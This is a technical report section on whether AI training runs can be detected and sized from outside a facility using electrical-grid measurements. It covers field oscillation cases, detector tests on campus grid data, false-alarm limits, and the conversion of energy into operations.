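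Clock errors can spoil measurements of angle, so engineers at Dominion Energy, Virginia's main electric utility, preferred voltage magnitude when they traced power swings to a data centre. A clock that corrects itself once a second could even create a false spectral line at 1 Hz, where a verifier would look for training. Recording both quantities is probably safest, since clock errors don't affect voltage magnitude.

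An ordinary phasor measurement unit reports 30 or 60 times a second, which is fast enough for a cadence of about 1 Hz. Filtering in these units distorts faster oscillations, but it may interfere less with detecting them than with measuring their size. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations?*, prove that two common detection methods remain largely reliable despite the filtering. This is probably because the filter weakens the surrounding noise along with the oscillation.

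Phasor measurement units can show the wrong frequency. Fan and colleagues describe a case in Texas in October 2024, when phasor data showed the power of a large electronic load oscillating at 7.5 Hz. A faster recording later revealed that the true frequency was 23 Hz. A full-waveform recording avoids this error and also captures harmonics.

### A supercomputer measured from a kilometre away

In the only experiment that directly tests a computing load from outside the facility, Alexakis and colleagues switched the load of several supercomputer nodes up and down once a second. The voltage in their laboratory, about a kilometre away on the same substation, swung by 0.2 volt. They wanted to show that someone who rents computers could make a facility's load oscillate and disturb the grid. They recorded one phase in the laboratory because they could not measure the voltage at the facility itself.

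The swing appeared as soon as the test started, with a clear line at 1 Hz in the spectrum, even though the test used only a small share of the machine and the site had battery and flywheel support. The experiment therefore confirms that a slow variation can pass through a facility's power equipment and reach someone else's outlet.

The nodes used ordinary processors because the machine's graphics chips were not available yet. This probably matters little, since a workstation graphics card in a separate test closely followed a commanded on-and-off load up to about 2 Hz. A more important limitation is that the load was deliberate and its timing known, while a verifier might have to search for the less regular rhythm of a real training run.

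The one-kilometre distance is weak evidence of how far the method can reach. On a 230-volt supply, a 0.2-volt change is about 0.09%. If the grid had been as stiff as in the 5,000 MVA example, causing that change with active power alone would have required a swing of about 44 megawatts, far more than a few nodes could draw. The shared part of the grid was probably much weaker, or the reactive power changed as well. Alexakis and colleagues do not give the size of the power swing or the shared impedance, so their result is not enough to predict the signal from a different facility. Repeating the test with both values known, at outlets on several feeders and substations, would help a great deal.

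### Oscillations that utilities traced to data centres

Utilities have also recorded unplanned, regular oscillations from working data centres. Most came from the control of power equipment, but one seems more likely to have come from a computing load.

| Place and date | Frequency | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data centre, 2017 | 11 Hz | Server power supplies interacting with the facility's wiring |
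| Dominion Energy's grid, June 2022 | 14.7 Hz | Control of a data centre's UPS units |
| Midwestern United States, 2023 | 1 Hz, setting off 11 Hz | Data-centre power electronics cycling by mistake |
| Texas, October 2024 | 23 Hz | Control of power supplies in a large electronic load |
| Dominion Energy's grid, 2024 to 2025 | 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 Hz | A data centre's normal load |

In July 2025, Dominion's operators noticed that the power on a 230-kilovolt line was swinging by 10 to 15 megawatts. Another line had just gone out of service, and they suspected that the grid had become unstable. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) traced the swings to a data centre rated at 100 megawatts. Its power draw had been swinging in the same way before the outage, which had only redirected more of that power onto the 230-kilovolt line.

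The swings repeated at 0.4 Hz, within the range expected for training. Mishra and colleagues then examined about a year of recordings, starting when the data centre's connection entered service. From June to early September 2024, its load swings repeated at 0.7 Hz. The most common frequency after that was 0.2 Hz, and the 0.4 Hz pattern appeared only after nearly a year. Each pattern lasted at least several days.

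This is the best evidence that a data centre's normal operation can produce a slow, regular signal that instruments outside the building can detect. The paper does not identify what the data centre was computing, so it isn't evidence that anyone has detected training. A pattern that lasts for days would fit a training run, but it could also come from other repetitive computing or from equipment such as cooling.

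Dominion's instruments were at substations and measured current as well as voltage. The engineers used the relation between voltage and power to confirm where the swings came from, so the voltage did carry some of the signal. On a grid with a short-circuit capacity of 5,000 MVA, as in the earlier example, swings of 10 to 15 megawatts would change the voltage at a 120-volt outlet by about 0.02 to 0.04 volt.

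The signal also spread out quickly. At the next large substation, the swings split among two transformers and three other lines, and the engineers found no relevant effect on the nearest power plant. A verifier's outlet should therefore be on the data centre's side of such a substation if possible.

The 2022 oscillation was much stronger. It lasted about two hours one night, and staff at three substations noticed flickering. According to Fan and colleagues, the voltage on the 115-kilovolt network varied by 4% from peak to peak, which would be nearly 5 volts at a 120-volt outlet. In *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center*, Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) found that the oscillation was mostly in reactive power. The data centre's owner confirmed that the input stage of the UPS units had caused it, so a strong signal from a data centre can have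 nothing to do with its computing.

The same recordings show another problem for verifiers. The voltage dropped briefly once every second, both before and during the oscillation, and the drops were larger for about ten seconds of every minute. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a data centre's duty cycle could explain this minute-long pattern. The drops produced spectral lines at 1 Hz and its multiples, so a detector searching for training near 1 Hz could have raised an alarm. But the drops came precisely once a second, whereas the cadence of a training run tends to drift, so a very steady line may be a sign that something other than training produced it.

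*From Grid to Chip* reports that in the Midwestern case, a data centre's power electronics cycled once a second by mistake, and each pulse set off a brief 11 Hz oscillation. The data centre's power did vary at 1 Hz, but again training was not the cause. The Texas oscillation is easier to tell apart from training because its frequency is higher. It reached 50 megawatts peak to peak when the load drew about 320 megawatts, and it stopped for good after the operator updated the equipment's firmware.

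Sudden changes can travel much further than these oscillations. On 22 July 2026, a line fault in Northern Virginia caused many data centres to switch to backup power, which removed about 3,000 megawatts of load from the grid, according to *Large Load Risk*, published by Texas RE, a regional body that oversees grid reliability. Ting Labs, which runs a network of 1.4 million home sensors, recorded the disturbance across the whole Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of the eastern half of North America.

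This shows that cheap sensors at ordinary outlets can detect a change in power use at data centres hundreds of kilometres away. However, the change was 100 times as large as a 30-megawatt swing, and it raised the frequency of the entire grid because generators were suddenly producing too much power. A training step reverses its change in power within about a second, which gives the frequency little time to move, so a verifier following training has to rely mainly on local changes in voltage and angle.

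### Distortion of the 60 Hz wave

In 2024, Bloomberg analysed readings from Whisker Labs' Ting home sensors and reported that homes with strong harmonic distortion of the grid's voltage wave were often near data centres. Utilities disputed the analysis. Even a reliable link would not show that data centres caused the distortion, because they are often in built-up areas with many other electronic loads. A better test would be to record the distortion before and after a new data centre opens, and on feeders at different distances from it.

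The route from a data centre to a home is also uncertain. According to *Evaluation of Harmonic Transfer between Transmission and Distribution Network based on Measurements*, engineers usually assume that harmonics pass from higher to lower voltage levels at the same strength, because they don't know how much the strength really changes. Despite this uncertainty, staff of the Missouri Public Service Commission in 2025 shared another expert's concern about harmonics from large loads. The expert had proposed using total harmonic distortion, which compares the combined harmonics with the main wave, to charge these customers for the costs they cause. Such a rule could lead to more measurements near data centres, which a verifier could also use.

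Harmonics are hard to attribute even inside a building. Parshall examined recordings from the main supply of a Caltech campus building with a load of about 252 kilovolt-amperes. The fifth harmonic, at 300 Hz, was 13% as large as the main 60 Hz current, and it varied by about 3.4 amperes from one recording to the next. The meters could resolve harmonics of 0.04 to 0.10 ampere, so the building's other equipment was again the main limit on attribution.

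Modern power supplies add little to this background. In a 1-kilowatt design that Parshall cites, total distortion was 1.4% at full load and about 2 to 7% at a third to half load. Sixteen H100 chips with their servers draw about 16 kilowatts, or 19 amperes on each phase of a 480-volt supply. Even at 7%, their harmonics would total about 1.3 amperes, well below the variation in the fifth harmonic alone. Parshall leaves open whether such a group might stand out at the 11th and 13th harmonics, because he found no measurements of how much of each harmonic a server produces.

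A data centre with thousands of chips would produce much more harmonic current, but measuring it would still be a poor way to follow training. In the design that Parshall cites, distortion is a larger percentage of the current at low load, but the current is smaller. The harmonics are roughly 1 to 2% of the full-load current at a third to half load, and 1.4% at full load. The harmonic current could therefore stay almost constant while the power rises and falls with every training step. A double-conversion UPS would mask any small change with the harmonics of its own input stage.

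## How small a training run can be picked out from other loads?

A good meter can register the power swing of a single training server, but recognising it is harder because other customers on the line also switch equipment on and off. A verifier has to work out whether the variation at the training run's frequency is larger than what those other loads produce at that frequency.

A detector's threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed runs. Suppose a line without training usually scores between 0.5 and 2 but sometimes reaches 4, and a small training run brings the score to about 3. A threshold of 2.5 catches most such runs but raises false alarms when the other loads are busy. A threshold of 5 raises almost no false alarms but misses the runs. Reducing both errors requires a larger run, a quieter line or a longer recording.

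A longer recording reduces the random error in estimating the strength of the background variation from other loads. An estimate from one short stretch is typically off by about 100%. Averaging 100 stretches reduces the error to 10%, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 1%. A training run that adds 10% to the variation would then stand out if the background stayed constant. But if the background ranges from 80% to 125% of its usual strength from day to day, a reading of 110% could come from training or from an ordinary busy day, and more averaging can't distinguish the two.

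Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, call this limit an SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) wall. Below it, a detector is unreliable however long it observes. Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016), in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing*, proved that a detector that had seemed exempt also has a wall when its user is unsure how the noise is spread across frequencies. Both papers are about radio, but power lines have the same problem. Comparing a suspicious frequency with its neighbours cancels any change that affects them all equally, but it doesn't help if a pump starts pulsing at exactly that frequency.

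### Adding training to recordings of real grids

Parshall tested detectors against real backgrounds by adding the logged power of training jobs to recordings from two working networks. He says an AI model wrote the appendix that reports these tests, so other researchers should repeat them before anyone relies on any of its figures. The grid recordings and job logs are available.

One set of recordings comes from the Caltech campus. *A Digital Twin of an Electrical Distribution Grid* (Xie, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes the campus network, which supplies offices, data centres, central cooling and many car chargers, and has its own solar panels, fuel cells and gas generators. Parshall used one reading a second from three meters. The other set comes from Berkeley Lab. Stewart, Liao and Roberts (2016) published three months of readings in *Open μPMU* from three sensors on a 12-kilovolt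 network there, each reporting 120 times a second. Parshall used about 12 days of readings from one sensor.

The simulated site has 16 H100 chips and draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling. In most tests it runs either the Llama-2 fine-tuning job, whose power swings by about 2.4 kilowatts every ten seconds, or a training run of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, whose power swings by 7.4 to 8.1 kilowatts every 13.4 seconds. The second job's power was logged on eight chips, and Parshall doubled it to represent 16.

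The results depend heavily on how the site connects to the three phases. If it draws from only one, a detector can use the phase unbalance,

U = P_a − (P_b + P_c) ÷ 2

where P_a is the load on the phase being checked and P_b and P_c are the loads on the other two. Suppose that each phase carries 400 kilowatts, so U is 0. If ordinary loads add 10 kilowatts to every phase, U stays at 0. If a training site adds 2.4 kilowatts to phase a alone, U becomes 2.4. But if the site spreads the same 2.4 kilowatts over all three phases, U stays at 0 again. The detector then has to use the total load, which includes everyone else's variation.

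For each meter and season, the detector learned the usual strength of the variation at each frequency from one week of data. Parshall used a second week to set the threshold so that about one hour a day would exceed it when no AI training was running. He then scored two further weeks, or 336 hours, in which he expected about 14 false alarms. He did this with each hour cut into 500-second stretches and again with 100-second stretches.

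The table shows how often the detector found the fine-tuning job. The last column shows how many chips the job had to use for the detector to find it in 80% of hours. It comes from an earlier version of the test, which used a stricter threshold.

| Load on the line | 16 chips on one phase | 16 chips over three phases | Chips needed over three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 252 kVA, one Caltech building | Every hour | 32% of hours at best | Not given |
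| 724 kVA, Berkeley Lab | Every hour | No better than chance | 35 to 37 |
| 1.2 MVA, part of the Caltech campus | Every hour | No better than chance | 51 to 120 |
| 5.5 MVA, Caltech's main supply | Every hour with 500-second stretches, at most 1% with 100-second ones | No better than chance | 144 to 176 |

A kilovolt-ampere (kVA) is a unit of voltage times current, and 1 MVA is 1,000 kVA. One kVA equals one kilowatt when the voltage and current rise and fall together. The chip counts assume that the swing is proportional to the number of chips.

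For one phase on the Berkeley line, a swing of only 0.50 to 0.59 kilowatts, less than 0.1% of the line's load, was enough for detection in 80% of hours. On the 5.5 MVA line, the length of the stretches matters because a 500-second stretch separates frequencies 0.002 Hz apart, while a 100-second stretch separates them only to 0.01 Hz and so mixes more of the background in with the signal.

Some of the perfect detection rates are less impressive than they look because they came with many false alarms. With 100-second stretches, the detector reported training in 122 of 336 hours without training at the building in March, and in 178 of 336 such hours on the 1.2 MVA line in summer.

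When the site used all three phases, a larger swing improved detection at the building but not on the main supply. At the building, the detector found the Llama-8B run in every hour in winter and summer, but in only 3% of hours in March. Other equipment had been pulsing at many frequencies during the March learning week, so the detector had excluded 63% of its range. On the 5.5 MVA line, it did no better than chance in any season.

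The last column of the table suggests that, as a rule of thumb, a training site spread over three phases may need a swing of around 1% of the other load on the line to be picked out. Multiplying out the swings and dividing by the load on each line gives about 0.4 to 1.6%. These figures come from only three lines at two campuses, so the threshold could be quite different in a factory district or on a residential street.

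The three-phase results matter more for most AI facilities because large sites balance their load across the phases. The logged jobs are also slower than many large runs, and one reading a second would be too few to follow a pattern that repeats every second.

### Detecting a site when it switches on

When a site starts up, its whole load appears at once, which for the 16-chip site is about ten times the swing of the fine-tuning job. Parshall tested a second detector that compares the average load before and after each moment, over windows of 2 to 60 minutes. He assumed that the cooling starts with the chips, which makes the increase in load larger.

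| Load on the line | 16 chips on one phase | 16 chips over three phases |
|---|---|---|
| 252 kVA | 98 to 100% of start-ups | 98 to 100% |
| 1.2 MVA | 98 to 100% | 24% at best |
| 5.5 MVA | From none to all, depending on season and threshold | No better than chance |

With 32 chips spread over three phases, the detector found 91 to 99% of start-ups on the 1.2 MVA line in March and summer. It used the lower of two thresholds, which had produced 5 to 21 false alarms a week in the 16-chip tests.

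A small training run is hard to pick out because other loads produce similar steps. At the Caltech substation, ordinary equipment caused a step of 30 to 53 kilowatts about once a day, which is more than the whole 16-chip site draws. Nights were quieter, but with readings averaged over one or two minutes, a step of 18 to 20 kilowatts still came about once in five nights, so the site stood out only slightly. The Berkeley line had steps as large as the site's even at night.

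A single unusual event can also make the threshold too high. In March, a load of about 970 kVA switched on or off on Caltech's main supply during the week used to set the threshold. Parshall had based the threshold on the largest step in that week, so the detector then missed every start-up. His other detector avoided this by using the seventh-highest hour instead of the highest.

A utility can remove much of the background by subtracting the readings of customers' own meters from the reading on the line that supplies them. When Parshall tried this on the Caltech network, the largest natural steps shrank by a fifth to a third over windows of about one to two minutes. An outside verifier would need the utility's help to do the same. Neither method detects the start of a run that began before measurement did, but the regular swing lasts as long as the run.

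### Why false alarms are hard to control

Grid engineers can choose a detection threshold from a target false-alarm rate. *Detection of Periodic Forced Oscillations in Power Systems* (Follum and Pierre, 2016) describes one method, designed for finding equipment that makes the grid oscillate. The threshold is higher at frequencies where the background is stronger.

Such methods work well in steady random noise, where the chance that the strength at one frequency exceeds γ times its average is e^(−γ). To keep the chance of a false alarm across 100 frequencies at 1 in 1,000, γ must satisfy

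100 × e^(−γ) = 0.001, which gives γ ≈ 11.5.

If the background becomes twice as strong for an hour, the chance of a false alarm at each frequency rises to e^(−11.5 ÷ 2), or about 0.3%, and the chance of at least one rises from 0.1% to about 27%.

Parshall tried a version of this method that averages many stretches, aiming for one false alarm in 1,000 hours. At that rate, the 120 hours at Berkeley should have included 0.12 hours with false alarms, but they included 37 to 110, depending on the frequency range and on which part of the recording supplied the averages. The 84 hours at Caltech should have included 0.084, but they included 27 to 84, so in the worst case every hour had a false alarm. Averaging may have added to the false alarms because it puts the threshold closer to the expected background, where a small change is enough to cross it.

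The method also failed on the hours it had learned the averages from, so unfamiliar data was not the main cause. By Parshall's measure, the background on the Berkeley line varied from hour to hour by 3 to 4 decibels, roughly a factor of 2 to 2.5 in strength.

Other methods may cope better. *Detection of Periodic Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Using Multitaper Approach* (Khan and Pierre) describes a test that needs no advance estimate of the background. However, a similar test in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues found at most 3% of training runs, because the length of the steps varied by about 10%, which spread the signal over too many frequencies. Most steps in Parshall's fine-tuning job varied by only 3 to 4%, so the test might work on a slower, more regular run. *Statistics-Based Thresholds for RMS-Energy Oscillation Detectors* (Follum, Holzer and Etingov, 2021) reports few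 false alarms on field data with another type of threshold, but it was used to look for grid disturbances, which are usually much larger than the swing of a small training site.

Parshall instead set the threshold using data from earlier weeks at the same meter, which worked much better. The typical test had about 1.2 times as many false alarms as he intended, but 8 of 34 tests had between 31 and 178, compared with the intended 14. Updating the threshold more often didn't help, since a threshold from the previous week did worse than an older one about as often as it did better.

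He also had to withdraw an early set of results because he had tested the first thresholds on the same 39 hours he used to set them, which made them look reliable. When he tested them on 202 new hours, three of them raised false alarms in 41, 118 and 121 of those hours. Even a test of normal length, 336 hours, with no false alarms shows only that they probably occur in fewer than 0.9% of hours.

### Other equipment with a regular rhythm

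Some background loads pulse periodically, as training does. The Berkeley network has loads that pulse at 1.00, 3.17 and 10 Hz, and one that moved from 1.17 to 1.19 Hz. They come and go, so a detector calibrated during a week without them would raise a false alarm when they returned. Two of them lie within the range that Kimpson and colleagues expect for large training runs.

Parshall's detector excludes frequencies at which a site's equipment regularly pulses, but training may pulse at the same frequencies. For a 32-chip site on the Berkeley line, the excluded frequencies contained 51% of the signal. The detector still found the site in every hour because one neighbouring frequency remained. When a longer learning period led the detector to exclude that frequency too, it found the site in only 1% of hours.

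It is unclear how common such rhythms are near 0.1 Hz, where the logged jobs repeat. Parshall compared the fine-tuning job with models of six ordinary loads, and only the training job produced steady lines for a whole hour. A laser printer's heating element, for example, pulsed at 1.4 Hz, but only while the printer was printing. Because the ordinary loads were modeled, the comparison can't show what other equipment might be on a real feeder.

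### Searching a country and watching one facility

False alarms matter most for a verifier who is searching for hidden sites. Parshall estimates that the United States has about 200,000 feeders. One false alarm a day on each would make 6 million a month. Getting only one a month nationwide would require a rate of about 5 in a million per feeder per month, roughly seven orders of magnitude lower. At that rate, a single feeder would produce one false alarm in about 17,000 years, so nobody could check the rate directly on one feeder.

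Watching one declared facility is much easier, because the verifier can combine many recordings before deciding. Kimpson and colleagues tested a way to do this in their simulation of a facility meter. They compared each five-minute recording with 5,000 simulated recordings without a main training run, and calculated the share p that scored at least as high. Each recording then contributes a factor of

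e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

and the verifier multiplies the factors together, raising an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If p is 0.01, the factor is 5, so five such recordings in a row give a product of 3,125 and raise an alarm after 25 minutes. If p is 0.5, as in a typical recording without training, the factor is about 0.7 and the product shrinks.

In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, this method raised three false alarms, close to the intended two. The verifier can stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above its target, which isn't true of a simple count of suspicious recordings. But this guarantee assumes the recordings are independent. If a new pump pulses at the wrong frequency for a week, every recording increases the product, and a false alarm is almost certain.

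### From current on a line to voltage at an outlet

Parshall's detection tests all used current or power derived from current, so the figures below for voltage sensing are this report's own calculations, not measurements. The same training site is harder to detect with a voltage sensor, because the sensor also responds to loads on other branches and to changes in the grid's own voltage.

Take a 12.47-kilovolt feeder with a short-circuit capacity of 100 MVA where the site connects, and with equal resistance and reactance. If the site spreads its load over three phases and its reactive power stays constant, the voltage-change formula gives

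(0.026 ÷ 100) × 0.707 ≈ 0.00018

when 26 kilowatts switch on. That is 0.018%, or 22 millivolts at a 120-volt outlet. The 2.4-kilowatt swing of the fine-tuning job changes the voltage by 0.0017%, or about 2 millivolts. If the whole site draws from one phase, the changes on that phase are at least three times as large.

The research-grade sensor at Berkeley has voltage noise of 0.0009 to 0.0018%. The start-up is 10 to 20 times as large as this noise, but the regular swing is only about the same size as it. Averaging over the roughly 360 ten-second steps in an hour could make the swing easier to detect by reducing random sensor noise by a factor of nearly 20. Stewart and colleagues note that this type of sensor can plug into a standard outlet, so a verifier would not need special access to high-voltage equipment.

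Other people's loads are again a bigger problem than the sensor. In *Characterization of voltage variations in the very-short time-scale*, Bollen and Gu (2005) linked voltage changes lasting between about one second and ten minutes to household appliances and transformer tap changers, which adjust the voltage in steps. A typical American step is 0.625%, more than 30 times the voltage change caused by the 26-kilowatt site. *Micro-Synchrophasors for Power Distribution Monitoring, a Technology Review* (2016) says that engineers had little practical experience separating signals from noise in such detailed measurements of distribution lines.

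Equipment close to the verifier's outlet can have an especially large effect on the voltage measured there. *Decomposition Problem in Process of Selective Identification and Localization of Voltage Fluctuations* (2022) describes a laboratory model of a low-voltage network with heaters of 0.4 to 3 kilowatts that switched on and off at fixed rates. One section of line had a resistance of 0.15 ohm. On a 230-volt supply, a 2-kilowatt heater draws 8.7 amperes, so it would lower the voltage at the end of that section by about 1.3 volts, or 0.57%. A neighbour's heater could therefore change the voltage at the outlet over 300 times as much as the 16-chip site's swing does. The verifier should choose an outlet close to the transformer, with few other customers on the same wires.

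Subtracting a second sensor's readings would also help, as it does when measuring the angle. If that sensor is on another feeder from the same substation, this removes most voltage changes caused by the wider grid and the substation's tap changer. At best, this would probably work about as well as a current meter at the start of the training site's feeder.

### Plausible sizes at each sensor position

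With a current meter on the supply of one building, a verifier could plausibly detect a 16-chip site, at least when it starts up. On a line of about 1 MVA, the regular swing of a site spread over three phases becomes detectable when the site has roughly 50 to 120 chips. At the start of a feeder carrying about 5.5 MVA, the site needs around 150 chips, or 250 kilowatts. In each case, a site that draws from only one phase could be much smaller and still be detected.

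At an outlet, the power swing of about 150 chips on the example feeder would change the voltage by roughly 20 millivolts. The estimates below assume that this is the smallest swing a detector could recognise. The 9% column assumes that the site's power swings as much as the fine-tuning job's did, and the 30% column assumes that it swings about as much as the Llama-8B run's did.

| Position of the outlet | Swing needed | Chips at 9% swing | Chips at 30% swing |
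|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the same 500 kVA transformer | 5 kilowatts | 40 | 10 |
| On the same feeder, near the site | 24 kilowatts | 160 | 50 |
| On another feeder from the same substation | 420 kilowatts | 2,900 | 900 |
| At the connection point of a large facility on a high-voltage grid | 8.4 megawatts | 58,000 | 17,000 |

The first row assumes a transformer with 5% impedance and four times as much reactance as resistance. The third assumes a short-circuit capacity of 250 MVA at the substation, and the fourth assumes 5,000 MVA, as in the earlier high-voltage example. The third and fourth rows both assume ten times as much reactance as resistance. A run would have to be larger to be detected at an outlet farther from the shared part of the grid.

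The 20-millivolt limit could be far too high or far too low, because nobody has measured the background at such an outlet with training in mind. Relative to the supply voltage, the supercomputer swing that Alexakis and colleagues saw immediately was about five times the limit. The data-centre swings that Dominion's engineers found would produce an estimated 20 to 40 millivolts, close to the limit. Weeks of recording at a quiet outlet might reveal smaller runs, but a single heater on the same wires could hide much larger ones.

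By these estimates, a 16-chip site can't be detected from an outlet that is not served by the site's own transformer, unless the site draws power from a single phase or its power swings by an unusually large amount. The 20,000-chip run in Parshall's example might be detectable from an outlet that shares the facility's high-voltage connection, but only if the facility's power falls by close to 30% in every step.

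## Can the measurement show how large a training run is?

A detector can recognise training without any information about its size. Kimpson and colleagues' detector uses only relative strengths within a recording, so multiplying the whole recording by a thousand would not change its score. For detection, the load's size matters only relative to the meter's noise. Their simulated facility drew about as much power as a single chip's board, with a peak of 850 watts on top of a constant 250.

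To estimate the size of a training run, a verifier has to convert the voltage change into power, work out how much of the energy the AI chips used, and then estimate how many operations they did with it. Each step needs information that the outlet doesn't provide.

### From voltage to power

The same power swing moves the voltage more on a weaker grid. In the earlier high-voltage example, a 30-megawatt swing on a grid with a short-circuit capacity of 5,000 MVA changed the voltage at a 120-volt outlet by 0.07 volt. If the utility takes a line out of service and the capacity falls to 4,000 MVA, the same swing changes the voltage by 0.09 volt. A verifier who still assumes 5,000 MVA would conclude that the swing had grown to 37.5 megawatts.

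A wrong value for the ratio of reactance to resistance can cause a larger error. The example assumes a ratio of 10. If the true ratio is 5, the swing changes the voltage by 0.14 volt, and the verifier would estimate 59 megawatts instead of 30. The phase angle differs by less than 2% between the two cases, so it is a better basis for estimating size, but the verifier still needs to know the short-circuit capacity.

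A verifier cannot work out the facility's total power from the swing alone, even with a correct figure for the swing. A 30-megawatt swing could come from a 100-megawatt facility whose load falls by 30% in each training step, or from a 330-megawatt facility whose load falls by 9%, as Parshall estimated for the site running the fine-tuning job. The steady part of the load also lowers the voltage, but the grid's own variation hides that drop, and tap changers at substations correct slow changes. A verifier could instead measure the voltage change when the whole facility starts or stops, if that happens abruptly.

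Without these numbers, nobody can convert the 0.2-volt swing that Alexakis and colleagues measured into megawatts.

Calibrating the measurement against a known load would help. Suppose engineers connect 5 megawatts of heating resistors at the facility in the example and switch them on and off at a steady rate. The outlet voltage should change by about 12 millivolts each time, so a later swing of 72 millivolts means a change in load of about 30 megawatts, whatever the grid's impedance is. This assumes the servers' reactive power stays constant, as it does for resistors.

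The resistors have to be at the facility, because a heater at the verifier's own outlet would mostly measure the wiring in the verifier's building. The calibration also becomes invalid when the utility reconfigures the grid, unless the resistors keep pulsing at a frequency the verifier can tell apart from the servers' signal.

An operator might offer to use its own servers as the known load. If it said it was switching off 10 megawatts of servers but switched off 20, the verifier's later estimates would all be half the true value. Readings from the utility's meter on the facility's supply line would be more trustworthy. But a verifier who can get those readings, or install resistors at the facility, can probably also have a permanent meter installed that measures power directly.

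Power is even harder to estimate from ripple, because the combined ripple of N supplies grows only with the square root of N. When the sum of the N ripples is squared, the products of different supplies' ripples average to zero, so the mean square of the combined ripple is N times that of one supply's ripple.

Ripple grows with the square root of the number of supplies, so a verifier who calibrated with 100 supplies and assumed proportional growth would mistake 10,000 supplies for 1,000. Using the square of the ripple's height to estimate the number corrects this but magnifies errors. If the measured height is 10% too high, the estimate is 21% too high. A change in the wiring or in nearby equipment could easily alter the ripple's height by more than 10%.

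### From the site's energy to the chips' energy

If the verifier knows the facility's power, adding it up over time gives the energy. Part of that energy goes to processors, fans, network equipment and cooling. Parshall uses 1 kilowatt per H100, about 80% of the server's rated power per chip, which is what jobs draw in practice. Cooling adds 30 to 110%, so each chip accounts for roughly 1.3 to 2.1 kilowatts at the meter.

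Epoch AI, a research group, made a similar estimate for Grok 4, a model that xAI released in July 2025. It put the training at 246 million H100-hours, where one H100-hour is one chip running for an hour. It then multiplied this by the chip's 0.7-kilowatt rating, by 2.03 for other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because average power is below the peak:

246 million × 0.7 × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 million kilowatt-hours, or 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

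A verifier would have to do this calculation in reverse. For 310 GWh, the result would be 246 million chip-hours with Epoch AI's factors, 194 million with Parshall's usual figure of 1.6 kilowatts per chip, and 148 million with his highest figure. Details of the site's cooling system would narrow this range. Epoch AI worked from xAI's often vague public statements, so its estimate doesn't show which factors would match a real meter reading.

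The Grok 4 site also had its own power source. Epoch AI reports that mobile gas turbines appear to have supplied most of its electricity during training. The voltage outside a facility responds only to the power it takes from the grid. Suppose turbines supply a constant 70 megawatts to a load that alternates between 70 and 100 megawatts, spending half its time at each level. The grid supply then alternates between 0 and 30 megawatts. The full swing still affects the voltage at the outlet, but a meter on the grid connection records an average of 15 megawatts, while the facility uses an average of 85.

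Baker and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting the site for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the measured power with the site's cooling equipment and heat output. Batteries are less of a problem for energy totals because they return nearly all the energy they take in over several months, though they can make a reading at any one moment misleading.

The chips may also be doing other work. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments and unreleased models as on final training runs. Even a facility used only for AI development could therefore use much more energy in a year than any single run does.

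### From energy to operations

The last conversion is

operations = energy × peak operations per joule × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the software achieves. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At about 1 kilowatt, or 1,000 joules per second, that is 9.89 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. With 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs

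10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹¹ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁴ joules ≈ 70 GWh.

Over 100 days, this is an average of 29 megawatts, the power draw of about 29,000 chips. Adding Parshall's 60% for cooling raises the total to 112 GWh and the average to 47 megawatts.

These figures depend heavily on the hardware and software. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Newer Nvidia chips also do more work per joule. According to Parshall, an air-cooled server with eight B200 chips is rated at 14.3 kilowatts and does the work of about 18 H100s. A liquid-cooled server with four GB200 chips is rated at about 0.66 kilowatts for each H100 it replaces. The table assumes that all these servers draw about 80% of their rated power.

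| Chip | Number format | Utilisation | Energy for 10²⁶ operations, before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 20% | 140 GWh |
| H100 | 16-bit | 40% | 70 GWh |
| B200 | 16-bit | 40% | 45 GWh |
| H100 | 8-bit | 40% | 35 GWh |
| B200 | 8-bit | 40% | 22 GWh |
| GB200 | 8-bit | 50% | 15 GWh |

The same 70 GWh could therefore mean 5 × 10²⁵ operations or nearly 5 × 10²⁶. The reporting threshold in US Executive Order 14110 was 10²⁶ operations, which lies between the two. The conversion factor also goes out of date. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a verifier using a two-year-old factor would miss about half of the operations done on new chips.

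A verifier who can only measure voltage at an outlet has to combine all of these uncertainties. If the short-circuit capacity is between 4,000 and 6,000 MVA, a 0.07-volt swing could come from a change in power of 24 to 36 megawatts. If that change in power is 9 to 30% of the facility's load, the facility draws between 80 and 400 megawatts. Together with the spread in the table, this makes the highest estimate of the number of operations nearly 50 times the lowest.

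Baker and colleagues see no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation from physical measurements, even with sensors inside the facility. They report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Training commonly reaches about 50%.

Chips also often repeat operations during the backward pass, recalculating results from the forward pass instead of storing them, to save memory. If they repeat the whole forward pass, they do four units of work instead of three, so the energy reflects a third more operations than the model needs. A rule on the size of training runs has to specify whether it counts these repeated operations.

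Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to model the operations per joule with small errors if the type of work is known. A verifier would multiply this figure by the power at each moment and add up the results to estimate the total number of operations. Without knowing the type of work, the verifier might get only what they call a "menu of options", such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was doing inference. The operator would then have to show the results of one of those options.

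Baker and colleagues also describe how an operator could hide work by misreporting which server did which job. Suppose that one server could have done 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while a second could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares that each server did its 100-unit job, when each really did its 200-unit job. It can then show the verifier the 100 units of each job that it declared and keep another 100 of each hidden. They suggest rejecting declarations that match servers to jobs this inefficiently.

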